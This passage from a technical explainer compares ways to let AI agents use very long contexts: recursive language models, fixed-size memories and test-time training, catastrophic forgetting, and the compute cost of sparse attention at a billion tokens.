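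Compaction doesn't suit the second and third kinds, because it works only when the model can safely discard some of what it has read. Retrieval doesn't suit them either, because no small set of passages contains the answer.

### The recursive language model, line by line

Zhang and colleagues propose a harness that keeps the input out of the main model's window but still lets a model read all of it. They call the combination a recursive language model. In simplified form, its program is:

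```
1  session = start_python(context = input_text)
2  session.add(ask)            # ask(text) calls a model
3  history = [question, length and first lines of input_text]
4  repeat:
5      code = model(history)
6      output = session.run(code)
7      history = history + code + start_of(output)
8      if session.answer is set: return session.answer
```

The payments company's agent from the previous section proposed 1,000 changes in six months, which come to 5 million tokens with their reviews. A manager might want to know how many changes the reviewers rejected purely for style.

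Line 1 starts a Python session, which keeps its variables from one command to the next, and stores the 5 million tokens in a variable named `context`. The tokens are in ordinary computer memory, so the model computes no attention over them. Line 2 adds a function, `ask`, that sends a piece of text to a model and returns the reply. Line 3 sets up what the main model will read: the manager's question, the length of the input (about 20 million characters) and its first few lines.

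In the first round, the main model writes a few lines of code that print three sample records and count the records (line 5). The session runs the code (line 6). Line 7 adds the code and the beginning of its output to the history, which grows by a few hundred tokens. The harness cuts off long outputs so that the model can't fill its window by printing the whole input. No answer exists yet, so line 8 does nothing and the loop continues.

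In the second round, the model writes a loop that takes 20 records at a time, about 100,000 tokens, and calls `ask` once per batch to label each record "style", "error" or "accepted". The loop makes 50 calls, each with a fresh window, and stores the labels in a list. In the third round, the model writes a line that counts the "style" labels and saves the total as the answer, which line 8 returns.

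The main model may have read only a few thousand tokens, but the 50 calls together read all 5 million. They made 50 × 100,000² / 2, or 2.5×10¹¹, comparisons per head and layer. Dense attention over the whole record would take 50 times as many.

Other agents can also run code and hand work to helper models, but they usually have to write out each request separately, which limits them to a handful. Here the call is part of the code, so a short loop can make thousands. The answer can also be a variable that the program assembled, so it can be longer than the model could write in one reply. In one OOLONG-Pairs run, the answer was a list of 10,731 pairs.

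### What recursion gained and cost

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for its calls to other models. At depth 0, the main model can run code on the input but can't call other models. Depth 1 allows ordinary calls, and at greater depths a call can start its own recursive loop. The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost per task in brackets where they report it.

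| Method | BrowseComp-Plus, 6–11 million tokens | OOLONG, 131,000 tokens | OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0 (input too long) | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Agent with keyword search | 51.0 ($0.71) | 38.0 ($0.61) | 24.7 ($0.75) |
| Compaction | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursion, depth 0 | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
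| Recursion, depth 1 | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Recursion, depth 3 | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

On BrowseComp-Plus, nearly all the benefit came from storing the input outside the window. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent that read the documents from a file, did slightly better than any recursive version. One run shows how a model can answer a question after reading little of the input. The question described a town festival named after a vegetable stew and asked who had won its beauty pageant in a certain year. GPT-5 guessed likely names of dishes and places, searched 8.3 million tokens for them, and found a promising article. It had a second model read the article, then checked the answer twice. The answer was correct, and the run cost eight cents. Zhang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5-mini would have cost $1.50 to $2.75 just to read a full set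 of documents.

Recursion mattered more when the answer depended on every line. On OOLONG, depth 1 scored 56.0 and depth 0 scored 36.0, because without calls to other models the code could only estimate each question's type from keywords. Depth 1 beat GPT-5 alone by 12 points, at about three times the cost.

The rise in OOLONG-Pairs scores from 0.1 to 58.0 and then 76.0 is a smaller advance than it appears. In a run that Zhang and colleagues describe in detail, the models only labeled the questions, line by line, and Python code then formed the pairs. All 20 tasks can be solved this way, since whether a pair belongs in the answer depends only on the labels and dates of each user's questions. Finding all pairs of reviews that contradict each other would be a harder test. A model would have to compare the reviews by meaning, and 1,000 reviews make 499,500 pairs. Splitting the text doesn't remove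 those comparisons, although a program might reduce their number by first sorting the reviews by topic.

Recursion can also fail badly. In the same run, the main model, Qwen3-Coder, had the finished list in a variable after the first step, but it recomputed the list five times, ignored the stored result and wrote out a wrong answer of its own, at a cost of $1.12. Without a warning in its prompt, this model would make thousands of calls for simple tasks. Recursion raised GPT-5.2's score on a set of long reasoning problems from 38.7% to 50.6%, but lowered its score on the mathematics problems in the set from 26.0% to 5.6%. The mathematics score rose to 32.0% once the prompt explained how to split those problems up. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the work with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, reports large gains on complex tasks at depth 1 but worse results than the plain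 model on simple searches. More recursion than a task needed led to redundant calls, long delays and answers in the wrong format.

Training seems to improve recursive models, at least small ones. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 1,000 examples of a larger model working recursively on unrelated tasks. Its score as a recursive model rose by a median of 28% across their four benchmarks, and it ran more than three times as fast.

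### Theoretical arguments for small windows

Belcak and colleagues consider their findings unsurprising because Alan Turing defined computation using a machine that has a finite number of internal states and reads a limited amount of its tape at a time. Such a machine can compute anything computable, but it may have to go back and forth over its tape many times, so the definition doesn't show that a small window is efficient.

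*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) studies a model that can suspend its work, solve a subproblem in a fresh context and bring back only the answer, while the harness stores the suspended contexts elsewhere. The paper proves that if each context can hold S tokens, such a model can solve any problem that takes up to exponentially many steps in S to compute. A model that keeps everything in one context would need a window of that exponential length. Adding tokens to each context therefore multiplies the length of the computations the model can complete. The theorem shows that a suitable way of splitting the problem exists, but not that a trained model would find it.

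Small windows may also help a model learn the right rule. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained small models on step-by-step problems such as add(square(double(2)), 1), with results taken modulo 10. The steps give 4, then 6 (from 16), then 7. One model read the full record of earlier steps, while a recursive model solved each subproblem in its own context. On test problems like those in training, the recursive model needed fewer examples, but the other caught up. On modestly longer problems, the full-record model's accuracy collapsed, while the recursive model stayed accurate. The full record contains accidental clues. If an intermediate result often happens to equal the final answer in training, for example, the model can learn to copy it. A model that never reads that result can't learn to do this. These are toy problems, but the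 finding gives reason to doubt that an agent will learn more simply by seeing more of its history.

### Knowing what to look for

All these methods require deciding what is worth reading. In the Kalamang and festival examples, the question contained the search terms or strong hints. The payments agent's bug is harder, because nothing in the complaint about refunds points to the reviewer's old remark about a bank's late rate revisions. A keyword search for "refund" misses the remark, and a search by meaning might rank it below hundreds of passages about refunds.

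A recursive model has a better chance because it can send every part of the log to a model with the question "Could anything here explain refunds that are slightly wrong?" A good model would probably flag the remark. But at the reading price estimated above for GPT-5-mini, about 25 cents per million tokens, one pass over the agent's 270 million tokens of text would cost about $68, and one pass over a billion tokens about $250. The next bug would need another pass with a different question, unless the agent had saved notes general enough to cover it.

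Splitting the log causes most trouble when no single piece looks relevant. Suppose the refunds go wrong only when a server restarts on the same night as a rate revision. The restart is in one batch and the revision in another, and each looks routine, so neither reader has reason to report it. The main model could recover the connection by collecting a timeline of all restarts and revisions, but it would first need a reason to look for both. With the full log in one window, the model could in principle connect the two directly, through attention between the tokens that record them. The GPT-5 scores on OOLONG are a reason to doubt that models do this reliably over very long inputs.

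## The case for writing experience into a fixed memory or the weights

Long windows and outside storage both keep the original text, which the model has to attend to or reread whenever it matters. Other researchers think a model should digest what it reads and then discard most of the text. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, give the example of a student who, years after a first lecture in machine learning, has forgotten the lecturer's first word but still benefits from the intuition. Training already does something similar when it compresses trillions of tokens into a model's weights, and they see no reason to stop once the model is in use. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, compare today's models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new ones.

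The model can store the digest in a fixed-size memory that it updates as it reads, or in some of its own weights. The two methods are closely related mathematically.

### A memory that doesn't grow

Ordinary attention has to keep every key, because softmax needs all the scores for each new query. Linear attention drops the softmax and multiplies each value by its raw score, which allows a rearrangement:

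$$\sum_j (q \cdot k_j)\, v_j = q \sum_j k_j^{\top} v_j$$

The sum on the right doesn't involve the query. The layer can therefore keep it as a running total, a table M, and throw the individual keys and values away:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + k_t^{\top} v_t, \qquad y_t = q_t M_t$$

The table is the same size after a billion tokens as after ten, and the work per token stays constant, so the computation needed to read a text grows only in proportion to its length.

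However, entries get mixed up. Suppose each key is a pair of numbers and each value is a single number, so that M is also a pair of numbers. Storing 5 under the key (1, 0) and 3 under (0, 1) gives M = (5, 3), and a query of (1, 0) correctly returns 5. Storing 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8) then changes M to (11, 11). The query (1, 0) now returns 11 instead of 5, and the newest key returns 0.6 × 11 + 0.8 × 11 = 15.4 instead of 10.

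The delta rule, used in DeltaNet, first checks what the memory already returns for the new key and stores only the difference. Here the memory returns 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4, so the layer adds 4.6 times the key and gets M = (7.76, 6.68). The newest key now returns exactly 10, but (1, 0) returns 7.76, up from 5. Two-entry keys have room for two unrelated associations, and storing a third damages the others. Real keys have more entries, so the memory can hold more associations, but the number is still limited.

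Another remedy is a forget gate, which shrinks the whole table by some factor before each new entry. Gated DeltaNet combines it with the delta rule. State-space models such as Mamba also shrink the old state and add the new token, but they keep a vector instead of a table.

*The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) measured how many items small models of each kind could recall on short inputs. A Transformer with standard attention recalled all ten, the most the test allowed. Linear attention with a forget gate recalled nine, plain linear attention three, and two versions of Mamba one each. All of them fell short of the theoretical limit for their state size.

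These models can also fail on long inputs for reasons other than size. According to *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025), models trained on short texts adapt too closely to the states that occur early in a text, and it helps to start some training texts from the state left by earlier ones. *KDA+* (2026) addresses numerical errors that build up over many updates to the state.

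The Recurrent Memory Transformer puts the memory in the input. It cuts a text into segments and places a few memory vectors in front of each one:

$$[\,m_{i+1},\ \text{output}_i\,] = \text{Transformer}([\,m_i,\ \text{segment}_i\,])$$

Attention works normally within a segment, and only the memory vectors pass to the next. Bulatov, Kuratov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Transformer to 1M tokens and beyond with RMT*, trained a small model with ten such vectors on at most seven segments of 512 tokens. The model could still use a stored fact after 4,096 segments, or about two million tokens. But the simplest facts, such as "Daniel went back to the hallway", involved only six possible places, so the memory needed to carry less than three bits (log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6). Bulatov and colleagues regard full attention as the upper bound on what their method can remember.

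### Learning while reading

The delta rule is a step of gradient descent. The layer makes a prediction (5.4), compares it with the target (10) and changes its numbers to reduce the error. If a layer can do this to a table, it can also do it to a small neural network. That is the idea behind Titans, which Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025) developed at Google. For each token, the memory network M tries to produce the value from the key, and its error is

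$$\ell = \lVert M(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

The update is then

$$M_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,M_{t-1} + S_t, \qquad S_t = \eta_t\,S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell$$

The gradient ∇ℓ is large when a token is surprising, so surprising tokens change the memory most. The term S carries some of that surprise over to the following tokens, since important information may come just after a surprising one. The factor α controls forgetting. The model computes α, η and θ from the text as it processes it.

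Tandon and colleagues dispense with the keys and values and continue ordinary training. Their model predicts each next token of the text it is reading, then changes some of its weights W to make the actual token more likely:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta \nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1}), \qquad \ell_t = -\ln p(\text{actual token})$$

The payments agent might read the reviewer's remark that a bank revises its rates after midnight. If the model gave "midnight" a probability of 2%, the loss is 3.9. One small training step might raise the probability to 3%, and lower the loss to 3.5, the next time a similar sentence appears. (These numbers are invented.) The model would also give a slightly higher probability to late revisions in other contexts, which is the reason to train on the remark instead of storing it.

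The model averages the gradient over 1,000 tokens before each weight update. It changes only the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network and uses ordinary attention over the latest 8,000 tokens. During training, the researchers had the model learn from each text in this way, then adjusted its initial weights so that this learning would work better.

*Nested Learning* proposes several feed-forward blocks in a row, some updated often and others rarely. A block that is rarely updated may still hold information that new material has overwritten in a block that is updated often. Hope, the model built on this idea, combines such blocks with a memory similar to the one in Titans.

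### What the experiments found

Tandon and colleagues trained models with 3 billion weights and compared them on books of up to 128,000 tokens. Their method predicted text better than full attention at every length, while Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet fell further behind as the text grew. The method also read 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast as full attention. But most of its advantage in prediction came from early tokens, and some of it was there before the first update, so learning during reading can't explain all of it. Training was also 3.4 times slower than for full attention on short texts, which developers use for most of their training.

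On needle tests, the results were very different. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Find a passkey | Find a number | Find a long random code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 99 | 86 | 64 |
| 8,000-token window only | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Mamba 2 with window | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Gated DeltaNet with window | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Learning while reading, with window | 6 | 5 | 3 |

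An 8,000-token window covers about 6% of the text. The models seem to have found the needle only when it lay inside the window, and the digested part apparently added nothing. The same pattern holds at shorter lengths, with passkey test scores close to 50% at 16,000 tokens and 25% at 32,000.

Titans did far better in its developers' own tests. At 16,000 tokens, its best version scored between 95% and 98% on three needle tasks, while Mamba 2 scored 5% on one and zero on the others. This is hard to reconcile with the 43% that a similar design scored on the passkey test at the same length in the experiments by Tandon and colleagues, though the set-ups differed. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) say that Titans is hard to reproduce because its code isn't public and its description is ambiguous. Their own version didn't always beat established models, although the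 memory component consistently helped. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports that a small Titans memory trained on between 10 and 50 facts stored them perfectly by the training measure but produced only 0 to 40% of them when asked.

Hope is better than Titans but still trails ordinary attention on the harder tests. At 16,000 tokens, it found a number 78% of the time, against 94% for a Transformer, and when there were several keys to tell apart, Hope scored 15% against the Transformer's 61%. The results on continual learning are more encouraging. Behrouz and colleagues had models learn two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from material in their context and then translate both into English. An ordinary model translated much worse than when it had learned each language separately, but a model with three extra levels of memory translated almost as well as when it had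 learned them separately.

None of these experiments comes close to a billion tokens. Reading 128,000 tokens in steps of 1,000 takes 128 updates, and a billion tokens would take a million. These methods also normally start from the same initial weights for every new text, so the model loses what it learned from the previous one. A persistent agent would have to carry the changed weights from one job to the next, which is harder.

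### How many bits a billion tokens hold

A fixed memory has a limited number of bits, so whether it can hold a billion tokens depends on how many bits they need. A token can carry at most 17 bits, but a model can predict much of any text and only has to store the rest, which its loss measures. In experiments by Tandon and colleagues, a model with 760 million weights had a loss of about 2.8, or 4 bits a token after dividing by ln 2. Better models need fewer bits and unusual text needs more, so 3 to 5 is a reasonable range. A billion tokens would then need 3 to 5 billion bits, or 375 to 625 megabytes, which would fit on a CD.

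A typical recurrent state has 32 tables of 128 by 128 numbers in each of a model's 60 layers. That makes about 31 million numbers, or 63 megabytes at two bytes each. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives a usual capacity of 2 to 4 bits per weight.

| Store | Capacity in bits | Compared with a billion tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state, 31 million numbers, every bit used | 0.5 billion | 10–17% |
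| The 88 million weights that the 760-million-weight model updates while reading | 0.18–0.35 billion | 4–12% |
| All weights of an 8-billion-weight model | 16–32 billion | 3–11 times |
| KV cache of the 60-layer model described earlier | 2,000,000 billion | about 500,000 times |

The recurrent state has to lose at least five-sixths of the information, and probably much more, because the recall tests suggest that models use their state inefficiently. Whether this loss matters depends on the task. An agent's log contains plenty of repetition, such as the same file read twenty times, and much of the rest will never matter again. But the model has to predict what it can drop, as an agent does when it writes a summary. The last row shows how inefficiently the cache stores information, and why many engineers would rather compress it than replace it.

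Capacity is not the main problem for the 8-billion-weight model. A billion tokens is only an eighth of a token per weight, whereas developers train on at least 7 to 20 tokens per weight, and on up to 60,000 when they want a small model that is cheap to run. But heavy training can use up a model's capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model on 17,000 tokens per weight and found that it could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same size trained on 20 tokens per weight learned the Spanish without getting worse at English.

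### New knowledge on top of old

Even when a model has spare capacity, training it on something new tends to damage what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Old and new knowledge share the same weights, much as the three entries shared two numbers in the example above.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained a 4-billion-weight model on twenty invented facts, one after another, such as that "Zorvathine" is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. When they taught each fact by repeating the same statement, the final model correctly answered 1% of the questions about the first nineteen. When they used 24 varied examples for each fact, including paraphrases, questions and consequences, it correctly answered 46%. Recall of an earlier fact depended little on how they had taught it and much more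 on how they taught the later ones, perhaps because repetition moves the weights further.

Training on the twenty invented facts with varied examples also lowered the model's score on 100 unrelated questions, mostly in mathematics and general knowledge, from 81% to 62%. That is a large drop for twenty sentences, and the payments agent's record runs to 270 million tokens. When the original model was given a fact in its prompt instead, it answered correctly 91% of the time, though under more lenient marking, and its weights did not change.

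Even when the model trained by repetition failed every question about a fact, it typically retained 69% of the extra probability that training had given the original statement. Two thirds of its wrong answers contained something from a later fact. Part of the problem may therefore be that the model can't retrieve facts it still holds, although O'Neill and colleagues didn't show that the lost facts could be recovered.

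Other work suggests that developers can prevent much of the forgetting. Marek and colleagues had a model write random text before its new training, then penalized any change in its predictions on that text while it learned. This somewhat resembles the nightly phase that Karpathy would like models to have. It nearly eliminated forgetting when they taught a 1-billion-weight Llama model to write Verilog, a language for designing chips. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traced much of the forgetting to words that never occur in the new text. Each training step pushes their probabilities down slightly, and a standard training algorithm magnifies those pushes. Correcting for this removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in models of up to 12 billion weights.

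Rehearsal probably protects general abilities better than rare details. When a model writes random text for rehearsal, it will often produce English prose or Python code, but almost never a remark that a reviewer made once in six months. Later training could make the model forget such remarks unless the agent deliberately rehearses them.

### Testing and correcting a model that keeps changing

A developer normally tests a model before release. If a thousand agents then each learn from their own work, the developer soon has a thousand different models, and the original test results no longer fully apply to any of them. Marek and colleagues note that further training can also change a model's safety behavior. The operator would have to repeat the tests regularly, and it isn't clear how often.

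Mistakes are also harder to fix in the weights. If an agent has recorded a wrong refund rule in a file, someone can delete the line, but the weights have no such line to delete. Training the model to stop stating the rule may not remove it, since O'Neill and colleagues found traces of facts that their model could no longer state.

Advocates can reply that only part of the model has to learn. The design by Tandon and colleagues freezes most of the network. Each block that does learn also gets a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed, to preserve knowledge from the original training. The 88 million changing weights take up 176 megabytes at two bytes each, so an agent could save a copy every night. If something went wrong, the operator could restore the last good copy, delete the bad entry from the log and let the model relearn the rest. This seems workable, but the operator would still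 have to keep the log.

### A short window with a digested past

Since the digest loses exact details and attention over long distances takes a lot of computation, most researchers in this area combine the two. Tandon and colleagues regard their 8,000-token window as short-term memory and the updated weights as long-term memory, and expect improvements in each to help the other. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) pairs a constant-size memory for the distant past with exact attention to nearby tokens. The version of Titans that does best on needle tests retrieves relevant material from its memory and places it before the current segment, where attention can use or ignore it.

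Released models such as IBM's Granite 4.0, Nvidia's Nemotron-H, AI21's Jamba and Moonshot's Kimi Linear already mix the two kinds of layer. *FG²-GDN* (2026) follows recent designs in using three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in such hybrids the linear layers help to construct the query and the full-attention layers look up the answer. This arrangement is good for recall, but it only cuts the comparisons to a quarter, and they still grow just as fast with input length, so a billion tokens would remain impractical. Replacing the remaining full-attention layers with short windows solves the compute problem but brings back the poor needle scores. Lengthening the windows may not fix this, since *Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (2025) reports that larger windows during training made hybrids worse on long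 inputs.

A digest could be more useful to an agent that also keeps its log in files, because it might help the agent decide what to search for. After six months of learning from its own work, the payments agent might not be able to quote the reviewer's remark, but when refunds go wrong it might suspect that bank's rates and look up the exact words. Other designs, such as Memory Sparse Attention, build the lookup into the model itself. None of the experiments above tests whether a digest would help an agent search this way.

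## Whether attention can be computed over a billion tokens

An agent can keep the exact words of its whole record in context only if the model can compute attention over them. With dense attention, a billion tokens is out of reach. Developers have therefore built several kinds of sparse attention, in which each token attends to only a selected part of the text before it. These methods already make million-token windows much faster. Whether they can scale to a billion tokens depends mostly on how the model selects that part, because in most designs the selection still involves a quick check of every earlier token.

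### Sixteen years on one processor

For each pair of tokens, an attention layer does two calculations, one to get the score and one to add the weighted value to the mixture. If the heads of a layer together handle d numbers per token, each calculation takes about 2d operations (d multiplications and d additions), so a pair takes 4d. A text of N tokens has about N²/2 pairs, which makes

$$4d \cdot \frac{N^2}{2} = 2dN^2$$

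operations per layer. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, use the same formula for their own model. With a width d of 4,096 and a billion tokens, one layer takes

$$2 \times 4{,}096 \times (10^9)^2 \approx 8.2 \times 10^{21}$$

operations, and 60 layers take 4.9×10²³. Nvidia's H200, a common data-center processor, does at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. It would need 4.9×10⁸ seconds, or roughly 16 years, just to read the text. A million tokens would take it eight minutes.

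More processors would shorten the wait but not reduce the total number of operations. Ten thousand processors would need about 14 hours to read the window, assuming they lost no time exchanging data. Writing the answer is slow too, because each new token takes 4dN operations per layer, or about 10¹⁵ for all 60 layers, which would take one processor about a second. If a single agent filled its window gradually over six months, the reading alone would keep about 31 processors busy the whole time.

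### Choosing blocks

Most of this work has almost no effect on the result, because trained models give nearly all earlier tokens a weight close to zero. *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (2026) measured the smallest set of earlier tokens that together held a given share of a query's attention, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of Alibaba's open-weight models, on six books of fiction. The set grew more slowly than the text, as a power of the text's length with an exponent below one. If the exponent were one half, a text a thousand times longer would need only about 32 times as many tokens in the set.

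A layer could therefore skip nearly all tokens if it could identify in advance which ones to skip. One way to do this is to divide the text into blocks of neighboring tokens and choose among the blocks. MoBA, an early method of this kind, averages the keys in each block, compares the query with each average, and reads all the tokens in the best-matching blocks and the current one. NSA, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, attends in parallel to compressed versions of all blocks, to every token in a few chosen blocks, and to the most recent tokens.

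If only one token in a 128-token block matches the query, averaging may make the block look no better than an irrelevant one. Lai and colleagues, who work mostly at the Chinese company MiniMax, avoid this with a small scorer that rates each token separately and gives the block the score of its best token. For each group of heads, the layer selects 16 blocks of 128 tokens, always including the current block, and computes ordinary attention over those 2,048 tokens.

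Choosing the top 16 is all-or-nothing, so ordinary training gives the scorer no direct signal about which blocks it should have picked. Lai and colleagues instead train it to match the weights that the main attention assigns. A model they trained from scratch used dense attention for the first 40 billion tokens, while the scorer learned, and sparse attention for the rest of the 3 trillion. In their tests, the scorer missed some of the blocks that the main attention would have ranked highest, but those blocks held relatively little attention weight.

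On a model with 109 billion weights, the method cut the operations per token 28.4-fold at a million tokens. On a real processor, it made reading 14.2 times as fast and writing 7.6 times as fast. Quality hardly changed on the synthetic RULER tasks, where a version converted from a dense model scored 72.1, against 72.0 for the dense model. But that comparison used texts of 128,000 tokens, so there is less evidence that the sparse model reads a million tokens as well as a dense one would.

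The savings are also limited because the scorer still checks every earlier token, so its total work grows with N², even though reading the 2,048 chosen tokens takes the same work at any length. In MiniMax's model, dense attention takes 16,384N² operations per layer, and the scorer takes 512N² if its vectors have 128 entries, as the reported savings imply. At a million tokens, the scorer already accounts for almost nine-tenths of the remaining attention work. At any length, the total stays above 1/32 of the dense figure, so the 16 years calculated above would still be at least half a year.

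### Choosing tokens, and compressing them first

DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which DeepSeek introduced in its V3.2 model, selects single tokens instead of blocks. For the current token t and each earlier token s, a scorer with several small heads computes

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_h w_{t,h} \cdot \max(0,\ q_{t,h} \cdot k_s)$$

Each head takes the dot product of its short query and the short key of token s, and replaces negative results with zero. The score of token s is the sum of these results, weighted by w, which depends on the current token. With two heads whose products are 3 and −2 and whose weights are 0.5 and 1, the score is 0.5×3 + 1×0 = 1.5. The layer then attends to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.

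*LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) shows what a scorer of this kind selects in a needle test. When the model processed the final question, the scorer selected mainly from the end of the text, a region near the beginning, and the planted line. Within that line, it favored the name the question asked about, the answer, and the "is:" between them. The same design reuses one layer's selection in the next, which halves the scoring work. GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, goes further and runs its scorer in only 21 of its 78 layers.

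DeepSeek's next models compress the text before attending to it, and their layers alternate between two ways of doing so (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Compressed Sparse Attention merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry, using learned weights that also draw on the four tokens before them. A scorer then selects the best 1,024 entries in the larger model, V4-Pro, or 512 in the smaller V4-Flash. Heavily Compressed Attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry, and each new token attends to all the entries without selection. In both designs, each token also attends to the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, since nearby words usually matter most.

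At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as V3.2, even though V4-Pro is the larger model. V4-Flash needs 10%. Unlike MiniMax's comparison, these figures cover the whole model, not just attention.

At a billion tokens, heavy compression would leave 7.8 million entries, about eight times as many as dense attention handles for a million-token prompt. The scorer in the other layers would be the larger problem. V4's scorer has 64 heads with 128 numbers each, so scoring one entry for one token takes 16,384 operations. Even with one entry for every four tokens, each layer would need 2×10²¹ operations. About 30 of V4-Pro's 61 layers use the scorer, and together they would take the H200 about two years, or less if the 4-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek uses for scoring runs faster.

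### The scan that remains

The table gives the number of comparisons each design makes in one layer for a single new token. The scorer makes the "small" comparisons, which use shorter vectors.

| Design | After a million tokens | After a billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Dense attention | 1 million | 1 billion |
| MiniMax; DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 million small, then about 2,000 | 1 billion small, then about 2,000 |
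| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, groups of 4 | 250,000 small, then about 1,000 | 250 million small, then about 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, groups of 128 | 7,800 | 7.8 million |

Scoring already takes much of the computing time at today's context lengths. *AttentionIndex* (2026) found that scoring and selection take 53% of the time when DeepSeek-V4-Flash reads a million tokens, and 58% for GLM-5.3. *Latent Sparse Attention* (2026) timed one attention layer of a smaller GLM model on an H200 as the text grew from 512,000 to 10 million tokens. At 10 million, the scorer accounted for 98% of the layer's reading time. If scoring took no time, the layer would read 58 times as fast and write 8.9 times as fast.

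Writing slows down for a different reason, which *Heterogeneous LLM Serving with General-Purpose Processing-Near-Memory for Retrieval-Based Sparse Attention* (Ham, Bae and colleagues, 2026) analyzes in detail. The model usually has to process only a few hundred tokens of new input per agent turn, because the system reuses the cache of everything before them. But for every token the model writes, the scorer has to go through the scorer keys of the entire text. For each token of text, DeepSeek-V3.2 stores 7.8 kilobytes of scorer keys, compared with 70 kilobytes of KV cache. At a million tokens, the keys take up 7.8 gigabytes, which an H200 can read from its memory in under two milliseconds.

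At a billion tokens, the scorer keys would take up 7.8 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 55 H200s. Each processor would have to read its whole memory for every new token, which takes about 29 milliseconds. That wait would be tolerable, but answering one user would occupy all 55 processors. MiniMax's M3 model stores more scorer keys per token and would occupy 104, while GLM-5.2 scores in fewer layers and would need 19. Serving many users at once doesn't help, because each user's text needs its own scan. Ham and colleagues propose moving the cache and the scorer to devices with large, low-power memory and processors beside it. In their simulations, this gave 2.1 to 6.1 times the output per watt, though the scan would take just as long.

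Other researchers try to shorten the scan. *HISA* (2026) first scores whole blocks and then runs DeepSeek's scorer only inside the promising ones. This made scoring up to 3.75 times as fast at 64,000 tokens without new training, but HISA still scores every block. *AttentionIndex* compares each query with a limited set of candidates and tries to find the tokens that a full scan would have chosen.

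*Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* (Fu, Wang and Li, 2026) eliminates the scan by sorting tokens as they arrive. In one setting, a layer has 32 heads and assigns each token to eight of them, so each head keeps about a quarter of the text. A new token reads only what its eight heads have kept, which is a sixteenth of what 32 full heads would read. That amount still grows with the text, and after a billion tokens it would be 2 billion entries for every new token.

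### Subquadratic's linear selection

To avoid this growth, the model has to find matching tokens without checking all of them. Search engines do this with an index built in advance, and attention can use similar methods. One is hashing, which assigns keys to buckets so that similar vectors usually share a bucket. The model then compares each query with the keys in only a few buckets.

The company Subquadratic says it has built such a method, though it keeps the details secret. In *How SSA Makes Long Context Practical* (2026), it criticizes DeepSeek's scorer, saying that "the complexity has been moved, not removed", and the calculations above support this. In its own design, Subquadratic Sparse Attention, each token attends to a small set of tokens chosen by content. The company says that choosing the set and attending to it both take work proportional to the length of the text.

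Subquadratic's published measurements fit this description over the range it tested. When the text grew eightfold, from 128,000 to a million tokens, the time for one attention layer rose 8.2-fold, from 46.5 to 381 milliseconds, while the time for dense attention rose 67-fold. Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues report in *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report* that the model reads 0.13% of all token pairs at 12 million tokens, and that at a million tokens it needs 64.5 times fewer operations than dense attention. Both figures are consistent with a fixed budget of about 16,000 tokens per query, although the report doesn't state one.

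Subquadratic released its current product, SubQ Savant, on December 2, 2026. *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that filling Savant's four-million-token window takes 2.0×10¹⁵ operations per attention layer, 575 times fewer than the 1,157×10¹⁵ that dense attention would need. The wait for the first token grows slightly faster than the input, from about 10 seconds at one million tokens to 45 seconds at four million. If the number of operations kept growing in proportion to length, a billion tokens would take 5×10¹⁷ per layer. Sixty layers would then need about eight hours on one H200, compared with many years for dense attention.

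Savant scored 92.6% on RULER at four million tokens, and none of the models Subquadratic compared it with accepts inputs that long. On shorter work, it is roughly level with small models from the leading companies but weaker than larger ones. It scored 84.5% on the document-reasoning test AA-LCR, slightly ahead of GPT-6 Luna at 84.2% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 82.2%. It trailed Sonnet on the software engineering test DeepSWE, by 66.4% to 71.0%, and by a wider margin on financial tasks, by 52.2% to 64.8%. The models' size and training also contribute to these gaps, so sparse attention probably isn't the main cause.

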